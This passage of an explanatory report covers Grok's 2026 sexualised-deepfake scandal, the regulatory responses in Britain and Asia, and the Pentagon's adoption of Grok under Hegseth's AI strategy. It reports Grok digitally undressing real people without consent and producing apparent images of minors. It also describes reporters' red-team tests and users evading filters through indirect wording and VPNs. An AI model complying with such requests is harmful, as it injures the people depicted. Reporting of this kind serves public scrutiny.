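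Oh's count averages roughly 160,000 images a day, the Times's 200,000 and the CCDH's 270,000, which are fairly close given their different dates and definitions. None of the three measured consent. The CCDH did not look at users' requests, so its three million images could include invented people and adults who asked for pictures of themselves. The evidence therefore doesn't show that all three million were non-consensual, although what is known about who tagged Grok makes it likely that a large share were.

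### The separate website and app

On 7 January Wired reported that users of Grok's own website and app were making far more graphic material than anything @Grok posted on X. AI Forensics had reviewed about 800 recovered items and found that almost 10 percent showed photorealistic, very young-looking people in sexual activity. Pictures made there were private by default, so outsiders could recover only a small and probably unrepresentative share. The 10 percent therefore does not estimate the site's total output, and it cannot be compared with the 2 percent from X, which was based on apparent age alone. AI Forensics later analysed two thousand user conversations with Grok, again found mostly nudity or sexual activity, and passed suspected images of minors to the French authorities.

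The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-safety watchdog, found that users of a dark web forum had boasted of making sexual images of girls with Grok Imagine. The foundation confirmed that its analysts had found criminal images of children aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from the tool, according to The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026). The link to Grok may rest partly on what the forum's users said.

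### xAI and Musk respond

X told the Commissioner that it had started its crisis protocol on 28 December and begun searching for offending posts. In public the company was nearly silent. When Reuters asked xAI about sexualised images of children, the reply was "Legacy Media Lies". The statements that looked like admissions came from the chatbot. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quoted a Grok post that cited "lapses in safeguards" and promised an urgent fix. Another Grok post apologised for a sexualised image of two young girls, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked the chatbot to write it. A chatbot will apologise when told to, so the apology is not evidence of what xAI knew or intended.

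Musk posted laughing emojis on 2 January in response to bikini edits of famous people, including himself. The next day he wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X and xAI later took the same position, telling the Commissioner that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The Commissioner rejected this argument because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business.

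The first visible restriction came on 9 January (8 January in some American accounts), when @Grok stopped making images for people without a paid subscription. Futurism noted that subscribers could still digitally undress people. Everyone else could still use the "Edit Image" button or Grok's website and app. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22 percent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. The group accused X of monetising the restriction. Still, the Times found that the number of images fell significantly after the change.

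xAI gave the Commissioner a more favourable account, in which it had also blocked @Grok on 8 January from answering requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. That is hard to reconcile with Futurism's description of what subscribers could still do. But AI Forensics' measurements suggest that xAI had changed more than the price. About half of @Grok's images had shown people in minimal attire around New Year, and by 13 and 14 January the share was below 10 percent.

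When Hegseth announced on 12 January that Grok would join the Pentagon's networks, the only restriction xAI had made public was the limit to paying users. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation the same day, and Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok.

On 14 January Musk wrote that he knew of no nude pictures of minors made by Grok, "literally zero". His denial covered only nude pictures of minors. Most of the images that the CCDH and Bouchaud classified showed people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing, so those studies do not directly contradict him. The Internet Watch Foundation's finding, published six days earlier, is much harder to reconcile with his denial.

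Later that day X announced a wider restriction. The @Grok account would no longer alter images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for paying or non-paying users in any country. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explained that Grok would also stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis and similar clothing, but only in places where such images were illegal. Outside the @Grok account, the images a user could make therefore depended on local law and on whether Grok correctly identified the user's location.

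### Tests after the restriction

Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews technology for families, reported in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) that on 15 January it was still "relatively easy" to get revealing deepfakes from a free account. Less explicit wording worked, and so did a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. The group used no sophisticated methods, but it did not publish the images or a success rate. The Times found that @Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the website and app still produced sexual content in private.

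Reuters ran a more systematic test and reported the results in February. Its reporters gave Grok photographs of fully clothed people, with invented stories in which the subjects were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed to any editing. In one example carried by The Independent, a reporter admitted that they had not asked a friend's sister for permission, and Grok produced the picture anyway. According to TechStory's summary, Grok made sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. In 31 of the 45 cases, the reporters had described the subject as especially vulnerable. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all declined.

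The fall from 82 to 67 percent might reflect better filters, but with so few attempts it could also be chance. The refusals are also hard to interpret because Grok sometimes gave no answer or a generic error message, or produced pictures of apparently invented people, as the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported. The reporters wrote their prompts to test whether Grok would take a lack of consent into account, so the rates do not measure how often ordinary users succeeded. Grok often complied even when told plainly that the subject had not agreed. xAI told the Commissioner that the block on sexualised deepfakes had covered every version of Grok since 14 January.

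### The safeguards by December 2026

In March xAI restricted the image section of its website and app to paying subscribers and limited how much free users could make in the chat section. That month X told the Commissioner that its measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. It did not say what number had been halved, and xAI provided no comparable figure for the website and app.

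In findings of 11 June, the Commissioner acknowledged newer, layered safeguards, including better detection of requests to remove clothing and of images of minors, but concluded that the companies had not shown these safeguards worked. The Commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies had shown this. They refused, calling a suspension unwarranted, but agreed to a yearly independent audit and quarterly reports with statistics.

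Wired reported that month that Grok's site was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. But researchers told Wired that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people. xAI's policy is difficult to enforce. Musk has said that Grok should allow some nudity as long as the adults are imaginary, so the filters have to distinguish invented people from real ones. Users were getting past them with indirect descriptions.

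xAI has continued to pursue users as well. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to generate sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported.

Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the January counts or the Reuters test in the second half of 2026. The evidence of improvement therefore consists mainly of the researchers' impressions from June and the companies' assurances. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued, alleging that the company had promoted robust protections while knowingly failing to block such images (O'Shei, 2026, *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok*).

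## January 2026: countries block Grok and Britain discusses banning X

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026, and all three had restored it by 1 February. British Prime Minister Keir Starmer raised the possibility of banning X itself, but no court or minister ordered a ban. By early December 2026, the British regulator had not made even a provisional finding against X.

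### Three blocks in Asia

Indonesia became the first country to block access to Grok on Saturday 10 January, according to Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). Meutya Hafid, the communications and digital minister, said her government regarded non-consensual sexual deepfakes as a serious violation of human rights, dignity and safety. Bernama's *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over AI-generated deepfake concerns* (2026) reported that her ministry also asked X to promptly explain the harm from Grok's use.

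Malaysia followed on Sunday. Its communications regulator said it had already sent notices to X and xAI that month, and the companies had replied that they relied mainly on users to report bad images. Such a system takes effect only after an image is public. *Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily restrict Grok* (Nusca, 2026) reported that the block would last until proper safeguards were in place. Experts quoted in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) said government action had probably been inevitable because deepfakes had become so easy to make.

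The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January, citing its laws on child pornography and cybercrime. X had announced its wider restriction on @Grok two days earlier, but the Philippine government evidently did not think that was enough.

The Philippine block was the shortest, ending on 21 January after xAI committed to removing specific tools over which the government had raised child-safety concerns. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X said it had added safety measures. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, on the condition that it could block Grok again if it found further violations.

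All three governments seem to have relied largely on what the companies told them, although Grok failed most of the tests that Reuters reported in February. The blocks may have contributed to the 14 January restriction, but regulators elsewhere were pressing X in the same days, and nobody can separate the effects of the two. The blocks were also fairly easy to impose, since they targeted the chatbot and left X available.

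### Starmer's statement and Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, contacted X on 5 January and gave the company until 9 January to explain how it was protecting UK users. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, said on 7 January that it had urgently asked X and xAI for information.

On 9 January, the day of Ofcom's deadline, xAI limited @Grok's image-making to paying subscribers. Starmer called the images "disgraceful" and "disgusting" the same day. He said X had to "get a grip" and added, "I've asked for all options to be on the table." Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, more specifically reminded X that the Act includes a power to block services. The choice to use that power belonged to Ofcom, and Kendall promised that the government would support the regulator if it did. TechRound,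 a British technology site, also reported the promise.

After X answered by the deadline, Ofcom (2026) quickly assessed the evidence, then opened a formal investigation on 12 January, the day of Hegseth's speech. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, a guide by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes Ofcom as unsatisfied with X's answer, but Ofcom's announcement did not characterise that answer.

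Ofcom was investigating whether X had met its duties to properly assess the risk of illegal content, take appropriate steps to keep intimate images and child sexual abuse material away from people in the UK, and remove illegal content quickly once it knew of it. It would also examine whether X's age checks kept children from seeing pornography. X had to update its risk assessments before making any significant change to the service, which could matter because the "Edit Image" button was only weeks old.

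Ofcom judges whether a company's systems are adequate, not whether a particular post must come down. Thousands of images on X were therefore good reason to investigate, but they did not by themselves establish a breach. To find one, Ofcom needed evidence of which risks X had assessed, what safeguards it had built and how quickly it had reacted, and only X could supply much of that evidence.

### How X could be blocked

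The *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) gives Ofcom no power to switch off a website. Ofcom can investigate and fine a company, but only a court can order a block, and only Ofcom can ask for one under these provisions. In the ordinary course the process would run as follows:

| Stage | Who decides | What they must establish | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Ofcom | Whether the evidence points to a breach | Binding demands for information, with fines for failing to answer |
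| Provisional notice of contravention | Ofcom | Reasonable grounds for believing that the company has failed, or is failing, in a duty | The company can respond; the notice may propose changes and a fine |
| Confirmation decision | Ofcom | That the company did fail, after considering its response | Compulsory changes, a fine, or both |
| Service restriction order | A court, at Ofcom's request | A continuing failure, and that the order is proportionate to the risk of harm | Payment, advertising or search companies withdraw their services |
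| Access restriction order | A court, at Ofcom's request | The same, and that a service restriction order has not been enough or would probably not be enough | Internet providers and app stores impede access |

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The company has at least 28 days to pay, and Ofcom can add a daily penalty if the breach continues after the deadline it set for compliance. Ofcom can require changes only to how the service operates in the UK or affects users there. Ignoring a requirement about child sexual abuse material, without a reasonable excuse, is a crime that carries up to two years in prison.

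Ofcom usually fines a company before seeking to block its service, but the law doesn't require it to. Ofcom can ask a court for a block if the company has ignored a required change or, where Ofcom required no changes, has not paid a fine. It can also apply earlier if the company would be likely to disobey, or if the risk to people in the UK is serious enough to justify applying without even a provisional notice. In every case, the company's failure to comply must be ongoing.

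The fastest route is an interim order. To get one, Ofcom would have to persuade the court that X was probably failing in a duty, that a full application had a plausible chance of success, and that the likely harm was too serious to wait for proof. To block access, it would also have to show why cutting off payments and advertising would not be enough. These powers have been in force since January 2024, so a rapid block of X was legally possible in January 2026, but it would have been an exceptional use of them. Ofcom said at the time that it had recently warned a suicide forum's provider that it might seek a court order, and even in that case it intended to issue a provisional decision first and wait for the provider's response.

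The court must take into account the rights of the company and its British users. It must also limit a block, as far as possible, to people in the UK and to the service in question, and give it an end date. The requirement that the failure be continuing became a serious obstacle once X had announced its restriction of 14 January, because Ofcom would then have needed evidence that the new measures were inadequate or that X was still failing in some other duty.

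The *Online Safety Act 2023* section on access restriction orders gives ministers no right to apply for an order or to veto one. It requires Ofcom to inform the secretary of state after a court has made one. Ministers could press the company in public, bring a new criminal offence into force, or ask Parliament for wider powers. Parliament did amend the Act later in the year. Section 70 of the *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* (2026) created a power to make providers prevent or restrict children's access to internet services, but that power would not support a general ban on X. Starmer could therefore put a ban "on the table" only by encouraging Ofcom to seek one or by proposing a new law.

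### Censorship charges and American threats

Musk replied on 10 January that Starmer's government was "fascist" and wanted "any excuse for censorship". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives, called for sanctions against Britain if it banned X. Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, warned in a television interview that the United States ruled nothing out where free speech was concerned, and would wait to see what Ofcom did.

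Luna and Rogers made their threats in response to a possible ban on X, which never came. Luna could propose sanctions but, as a single representative, could not impose them, and Rogers named no particular measure. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was preparing to give its staff access to Grok.

Kendall told the House of Commons on 12 January that the government's aim was to tackle violence against women and girls, not to restrict free speech. Ofcom said in its announcement that it was "not a censor" and that the Act did not require platforms to limit what people in other countries could see.

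Musk's objection is a serious argument against a ban but a much weaker one against the investigation. Blocking X would have cut British users off from much lawful speech to stop one feature of one chatbot. Ofcom (2026) acknowledged in February that a block could affect freedom of expression, that the law set a high bar for one, and that it was unlikely to apply for blocks routinely. But sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent was already a crime in Britain, even if a computer had made it. X could also comply by changing what Grok did with photographs, without removing anybody's political views.

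Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* noted that Britain could be next to block Grok if X failed to comply. Arnav Joshi, a partner at the law firm Perkins Coie, expected a slower process. He told TechRound that such cases typically involve several rounds of engagement with Ofcom and some temporary fixes, followed by further requirements and possibly a fine. His forecast has been more accurate so far, although Ofcom has not yet imposed further requirements or a fine. American pressure may have made the regulator more cautious, but no public evidence shows this, and X's change of 14 January gave Ofcom sufficient legal reason not to rush to court.

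### Ofcom's case from January to December

On 15 January Ofcom called X's new measures "a welcome development" and said its investigation would continue. It had sent X legally binding requests for information in the week after the investigation opened. In mid-February Ofcom announced its own test, which Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks technology regulation, lists as a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X. Ofcom's researchers would carry it out during February and March, using accounts and devices under the regulator's control. The audit could show what British users could still get Grok to do after the January restrictions, without relying on X's assurances.

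Ofcom said on 3 February that it was not investigating xAI and could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. Broadly, the Act covers services on which users encounter each other's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. The rules for shared content apply to a picture that Grok posts in a thread on X, but generally not to the same picture made by a chatbot for one user in a private conversation, without searching the internet.

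Ofcom could still act against xAI under a narrower rule, which requires services that publish pornographic material to keep children out with effective age checks. In February it was considering whether to investigate xAI under that rule. The rule protects children who might see the material but does little for the women depicted in it. Ofcom's inquiry into deepfakes could not cover the more graphic images on Grok's separate website and app, and a ban on X would not in itself have blocked that website.

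On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to concentrate on illegal content, setting aside the duties on children's safety without deciding whether X had broken them. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that pornography behind X's age gates had, in certain circumstances, remained accessible to accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults. X had changed its systems as soon as Ofcom raised the problem. Ofcom added that the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation, and the question raised by those reports remained unanswered.

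The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that the investigation had entered a new phase, in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. Ofcom described the stage more cautiously, saying it was still gathering evidence and examining whether it had reasonable grounds to believe that X had failed to meet them, which is the test for a provisional notice. The article also covered X's progress on commitments it made in May to review reports of hate and terrorist content more quickly, which are separate from the Grok inquiry.

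Ofcom's investigation of X was still open on 2 December 2026, almost eleven months after it began. Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice or fined X in the case, and had promised a further update before the end of the year. X remained available in Britain throughout.

Ofcom did take wider action on 9 September, when it warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026). The same day, it opened an enforcement programme focused on adult and messaging services. According to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a law firm's running list of developments, several of the 25 services that Ofcom had contacted as high risk were adopting StopNCII, a system that compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images. StopNCII can stop a picture from spreading after its victim has registered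 it, but it offers little protection against a chatbot that produces a new picture for every request.

### The data protection case, the new offence and Asato's lawsuit

The ICO can investigate xAI directly because making a sexualised image of a real person involves processing that person's data. On 3 February the ICO (2026) opened formal investigations into both X and xAI. It is examining whether they processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built adequate safeguards into Grok. It can fine them up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is a smaller share of revenue than Ofcom can take, but the ICO's investigations cover how the companies developed and deployed Grok as well as what appeared on X.

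John Edwards, the information commissioner, resigned in June after admitting to "inappropriate" humour (Stan, 2026, *UK's top data and AI regulator quits in a historic first*). His departure had nothing to do with Grok. The ICO appears to have announced no findings by early December, while Canada's privacy commissioner had published his in June.

The criminal law changed sooner. It was already illegal in Britain to share an intimate image without consent, or to threaten to. SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026) noted that since 6 February it has also been illegal to create or ask for one without consent, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Ministers had said on 12 January that they would bring the offence into force that week, but it took more than three weeks.

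The offence closely fits what happened on X, because a user who typed an instruction under a woman's photograph was requesting an image even if Grok refused to make it. But it came too late to cover the requests made in December and January. It also depends on whether an image is legally "intimate", and many of Grok's images showed people in bikinis. Ofcom has said only that the images "may amount to" intimate image abuse.

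The government also made it a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, according to the law firm Wiggin. Platforms must therefore manage the risk that people will use their services to commit it, as well as remove the resulting pictures. This extends X's duty to cover requests for the pictures as well as their publication.

None of these measures compensates the people in the pictures. Jess Asato, a Labour MP, sued xAI in the High Court in June for misuse of private information, alleging that people had used Grok to create fake sexualised images of her. *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the claim as a test of whether an AI developer is liable for sexualised images that its users generate. If Asato wins, people in her position could sue the developer without first identifying the anonymous user who made the request. The court does not appear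 to have ruled by early December 2026.

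## 12 January 2026: Hegseth's announcement and the strategy behind it

Hegseth made the announcement at Starbase, the South Texas site where Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, builds its largest rockets. Musk introduced him to the staff after a factory tour. The official video, the Department of War's *Hegseth Speaks During Arsenal of Freedom Stop at SpaceX Facility* (2026), lasts just over 45 minutes, and only a few sentences concern Grok. According to the department's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, Hegseth thanked Google for bringing Gemini to about three million users and then named Grok as the next model to join GenAI.mil. He said it would "go live later this month", but it did not do so until August. He added that "very soon" the world's leading AI models would be on "every unclassified and classified network throughout our department".

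Hegseth named a product and a month in his promise about GenAI.mil, but neither in his promise about classified networks. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reported that he had announced access to Grok on the Pentagon's networks, "including classified ones". Hegseth had not committed the Pentagon to putting Grok itself on a classified network, though Defense One's reading is natural because he made the two promises in consecutive sentences. The same day's press release, the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, came closer to that commitment by listing Gemini and Grok as models for all staff at "Impact Level (IL-5) and above classification levels".

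Part of the announcement was already known. The War Department had agreed on 22 December to put Grok on the portal at IL5, so Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit* (2026) described Hegseth as having "confirmed" the plan. He replaced the earlier target of "early 2026" with a specific month. The goal of reaching classified networks was not entirely new either. In December, Emil Michael had said that the portal's tools would later reach higher classification levels, and xAI had promised models for classified work. Hegseth now endorsed the goal himself and extended it to every network. He did not mention the live data from X, which the Pentagon had presented three weeks earlier as a decisive advantage.

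### Military data, "woke" AI and the images

Hegseth also ordered the department to open its data to AI. Each military service and other component had 30 days to send the CDAO a catalogue of its data. Any refusal to share data would be reported to Michael within seven days, and officials who kept blocking access risked reassignment or dismissal. The same rules were to apply to intelligence data. Hegseth argued that the American military had two decades of records from real operations, and that too many of them sat in separate databases where nobody could use them.

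*Pentagon embraces Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry*, an Associated Press (AP) report by Toropin and Klepper (2026), described the plan as a push to feed as much military data as possible into AI. This did not necessarily mean that xAI would receive the data. Hegseth spoke of "appropriate" data, and his written orders allowed the CDAO to release it to cleared users with a valid purpose. The catalogues had been required since May 2021, and he was now enforcing that requirement. The orders still mattered for Grok, because connecting a chatbot to more staff files makes it more useful and its mistakes more serious.

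He then redefined "responsible AI", a term the Pentagon had used for its ethical rules, to mean "objectively truthful" systems that staff used securely and within the law. He rejected "equitable AI" and what he called social justice infusions, and said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars" and that its AI "will not be woke". Musk had long marketed Grok as the alternative to "woke AI", so Hegseth's wording resembled xAI's own advertising.

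Hegseth did not mention Grok's sexualised images in his speech, nor did the Pentagon in its press release. The department's own news report, Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, repeated the thanks to Musk's team without referring to the scandal. The Pentagon did not immediately answer when AP asked about the problems with Grok. Neither the Pentagon nor xAI had said in their announcements whether Grok for Government would include Grok's image tools, though the department could have replied that the government version was a separate product and that a chatbot for office work need not edit photographs.

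### The memo of 9 January

Hegseth set out the strategy behind the speech in a six-page memo that he sent to senior Pentagon leaders on 9 January, the day xAI limited @Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. The control numbers on its first page end in "-25", which suggests that officials opened the file in 2025, before the scandal reached its height. Hegseth does not name Grok or any other company's model in the memo, which the Department of War (2026) released with the speech, and his orders apply to all of them.

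He set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with one leader who reports monthly. One project would develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Another was GenAI.mil. Five of the memo's terms bear directly on how a model like Grok gets in and stays in:

| Term | Who must act | Deadline | What it means for a model |
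|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil for all staff "at all classification levels" | The project's leader | First demonstration within six months | A place on the portal can lead to secret networks |
| New models within 30 days of public release | The CDAO, with suppliers | None for setting up the schedule | Each new version has about a month for checks |
| A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" | Michael | None | The board can waive requirements that are not in law |
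| Benchmarks for "model objectivity" | The CDAO | 90 days, or 9 April | The score becomes a main criterion for buying |
| "Any lawful use" in contracts for AI services | The under secretary for acquisition | 180 days, or 8 July | The maker's usage policy cannot rule out a lawful use |

Hegseth gave a reasonable argument for the 30-day term. He wrote that models were becoming "smarter and more robust every day" and that the department could not work with ones that were months or years old. An older model can be riskier if its maker has since corrected its faults. A month of public use is also a crude test. The Hitler posts of July 2025 appeared within days of a change to Grok's prompt, so the Pentagon would have seen them in time. But some faults take longer to appear, and the flood of digitally undressed pictures on X came months after Grok gained its editing tool. A month may also be too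 short for careful testing. The GSA was already planning its tests of Grok by mid-August 2025 and announced its deal only in late September.

In the speech, Hegseth called the board a "SWAT team" and held up Musk's rule of questioning every requirement and deleting "the dumb ones" as a model for the whole department. The board can set aside the Pentagon's own rules but not acts of Congress. The obstacles Hegseth listed for elimination included testing, certification and authorisations to operate, which are the formal permissions a system needs before it can run on a network. The memo does not list any rules that the board must leave alone. Michael, who would establish the board, was also responsible for getting models deployed quickly, so he had little incentive to refuse a waiver.

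The objectivity benchmarks could in principle have caused trouble for xAI. Hegseth banned models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, and Grok's February 2025 instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk or Trump was a very clear example. But the only ideology Hegseth named in the memo was "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion and social ideology". Grok's result therefore depended on how the CDAO wrote the test and whether it looked for political slant in both directions.

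AI companies publish lists of forbidden uses, and Hegseth wanted models without any such constraint on lawful military work. The "any lawful use" term changes only the contract, so a model trained to refuse certain requests will still refuse them unless someone retrains it. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's guide for contractors, predicted tension with ordinary commercial safeguards and suggested that some companies might need one product for the Pentagon and another for everyone else; xAI already sold Grok in two versions.

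According to Defense One, the new term also meant that a use of AI in weapons need only meet the legal standard that governs force in general, rather than the stricter expectation that people keep meaningful control over autonomous weapons. But Hegseth did not withdraw that expectation, so commanders might reasonably disagree about which standard applied.

### "Imperfect alignment" and a model with known failures

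Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told his officials that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He repeated this at Starbase in almost the same words. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how reliably a model does what people intend and avoids what they don't want.

Hegseth told officials to favor speed when in doubt, though he did not tell them to accept every fault. Before the memo, an official could have pointed to the Hitler posts, or to the images then spreading on X, and asked to wait until xAI had explained and fixed the cause. Now that official would have to argue that the fault was likely to do more damage than the delay. Hegseth also applied the same ranking to chatbots that draft job descriptions and agents that help plan strikes, both of which the strategy covers. A mistake that hardly matters in a job description could kill people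 in a strike.

The reporting rules create the same incentive. The CDAO had to track how fast the projects deployed AI, how long each cycle took, how much staff used the systems and how the systems affected missions. Hegseth did not ask for a count of errors or harmful answers, so an official would worsen the monthly figures by holding Grok back over a safety concern and might improve them by admitting it too early. Hegseth also told anyone inclined to block progress that they could "work somewhere else".

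Grok's best-documented failures of the previous two months were failures to refuse. It gave out home addresses and digitally undressed strangers because users asked it to. The Pentagon's complaint was about models that refuse too much. Hegseth said he would judge models only by whether they were accurate, relevant to the mission and free of ideological limits on lawful military work. The images on X would hardly have counted against Grok under that standard. But a tendency to obey is a weakness in a military system, where the user may be a disgruntled employee or the text the model reads may come from an adversary.

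Mike Brown, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he was "very enthused" about the combination of reforms (*What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*). Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, approved of treating AI as something many systems need, like electricity, rather than as a separate programme. But he wanted to know how the military would check the accuracy of a model's results before using them to make decisions. The strategy does not discuss this, and Hegseth had listed "test and evaluation" among the obstacles.

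### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth argued that the Pentagon should move quickly because the United States was running "a peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries ran an arms race. In his view, they could read American research and copy American models but had no equivalent of America's companies, investors or combat data, and a slow bureaucracy would waste those advantages. The strongest case for speed is that every model has faults, so a department that waits for a faultless one will never adopt any. Early use by staff also reveals problems that laboratory tests miss, and Hegseth wanted their feedback "within days not years". Michael later gave the example of defenders who have 90 seconds to stop a hypersonic missile from China, with human reactions too slow to do it.

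That example has little to do with a chatbot on an unclassified portal. If the Pentagon had tested Grok through the spring before adding it to GenAI.mil, the delay would probably have done little harm, because staff already had Gemini. Michael told reporters that more than 1.2 million of them had used the portal by mid-February, mostly for research, documents, spreadsheets and job descriptions (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’*).

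Competition is a better argument for admitting xAI, particularly on secret networks. Hegseth made it in general terms at Starbase. According to Fox Business' *Hegseth announces push to make US leader in AI*, he blamed a few dominant contractors for a closed, risk-averse system and recalled that SpaceX and the data company Palantir had both had to sue for the chance to compete. Michael gave a more specific reason in March. Until shortly before then, Anthropic's Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified settings. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in early January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid.

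Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to its access. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Michael said he feared that the software might refuse a task in "the next fight like this one" and put troops at risk. He said he wanted every major supplier on identical terms "because I need redundancy". In May he told a conference that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and never would be again, according to Defense One (2026).

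He gave these explanations after the event, and it is unclear how much the Venezuelan episode influenced a strategy that officials had probably begun drafting the year before. The memo does show concern about relying on single suppliers, because Hegseth ordered that systems be built from parts the department could quickly replace. This principle is sound, since a second supplier protects the military if the first fails, raises its prices or withdraws, even when the second is somewhat worse. But the need for several suppliers gives little guidance on which one to add next. OpenAI had received its contract almost a month before xAI, yet the Pentagon did not announce ChatGPT for the portal until February.

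Michael's objection to makers' usage limits was partly practical. He described to investors an AI agent that stops during a military task because of a safeguard its maker built in. "That's a risk I cannot take," he said, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’* (2026). He also made an argument about democracy, which is harder to answer. He told DefenseScoop that Congress writes the laws on surveillance, the president signs them, and agencies turn them into regulations. A company that adds its own rules, he argued, is making policy for the whole country without being elected. On this view, a company can refuse to sell to the military, but once it sells, elected officials decide what the military does. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) cited a source who said xAI had accepted "all lawful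 use" at any classification level.

Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought Michael was treating a technical question as a contest for power. She told DefenseScoop that the technology "fails in unpredictable ways", so a company that asks how the military is using its model may be trying to help the military use it safely. Laws are also general and change slowly, so where Congress has not yet considered what AI makes possible, "any lawful use" leaves the decision to the department. Michael replied that the department has its own safeguards, and that the ethical principles for AI it adopted in Trump's first term still applied. Hegseth's memo neither mentions nor revokes those principles.

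Michael's argument about who may forbid a use does not address the critics' concern about Grok in particular, which was what the model does without anyone intending it.

### The Biden administration's framework of 2024

President Joe Biden's administration also wanted the military to adopt AI quickly, and Defense One noted that its 2023 strategy likewise promoted commercial models. But the administration attached more conditions. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) banned agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons without a human in the loop. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff.

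For other "high-impact" uses, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist, an agency first had to assess the risks and test the system under realistic conditions. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. Officials in doubt were therefore supposed to wait, whereas under Hegseth's rule they were supposed to go ahead.

The two policies differ most clearly in how they treat exceptions. Under the 2024 framework, an agency's chief AI officer could waive a safety practice for one system, for up to a year at a time, after consulting officials such as those responsible for privacy and civil liberties. The officer had to give reasons in writing and report the waiver to the White House within three days. The Pentagon also had to publish the number of waivers every year. Hegseth's board meets monthly to remove obstacles, and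 he set no time limit on its waivers and did not require it to publish them.

The framework would not necessarily have kept Grok off GenAI.mil. It governed AI in national security systems, and its strictest requirements applied only to high-impact uses and decisions about federal staff, so they would rarely have covered drafting a memo. They would have mattered much more on a classified network, where a model might help analysts judge who is a threat.

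In January, Toropin and Klepper found it unclear whether the 2024 prohibitions were still in force. Hegseth had told the CDAO to bring the Pentagon's own AI guidance into line with his memo, but he could not cancel a White House policy. In June, Trump rescinded the Biden memorandum underlying the framework, and its "associated guidance", in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House said the old policy had imposed "ideological mandates" and fostered dependence on single suppliers.

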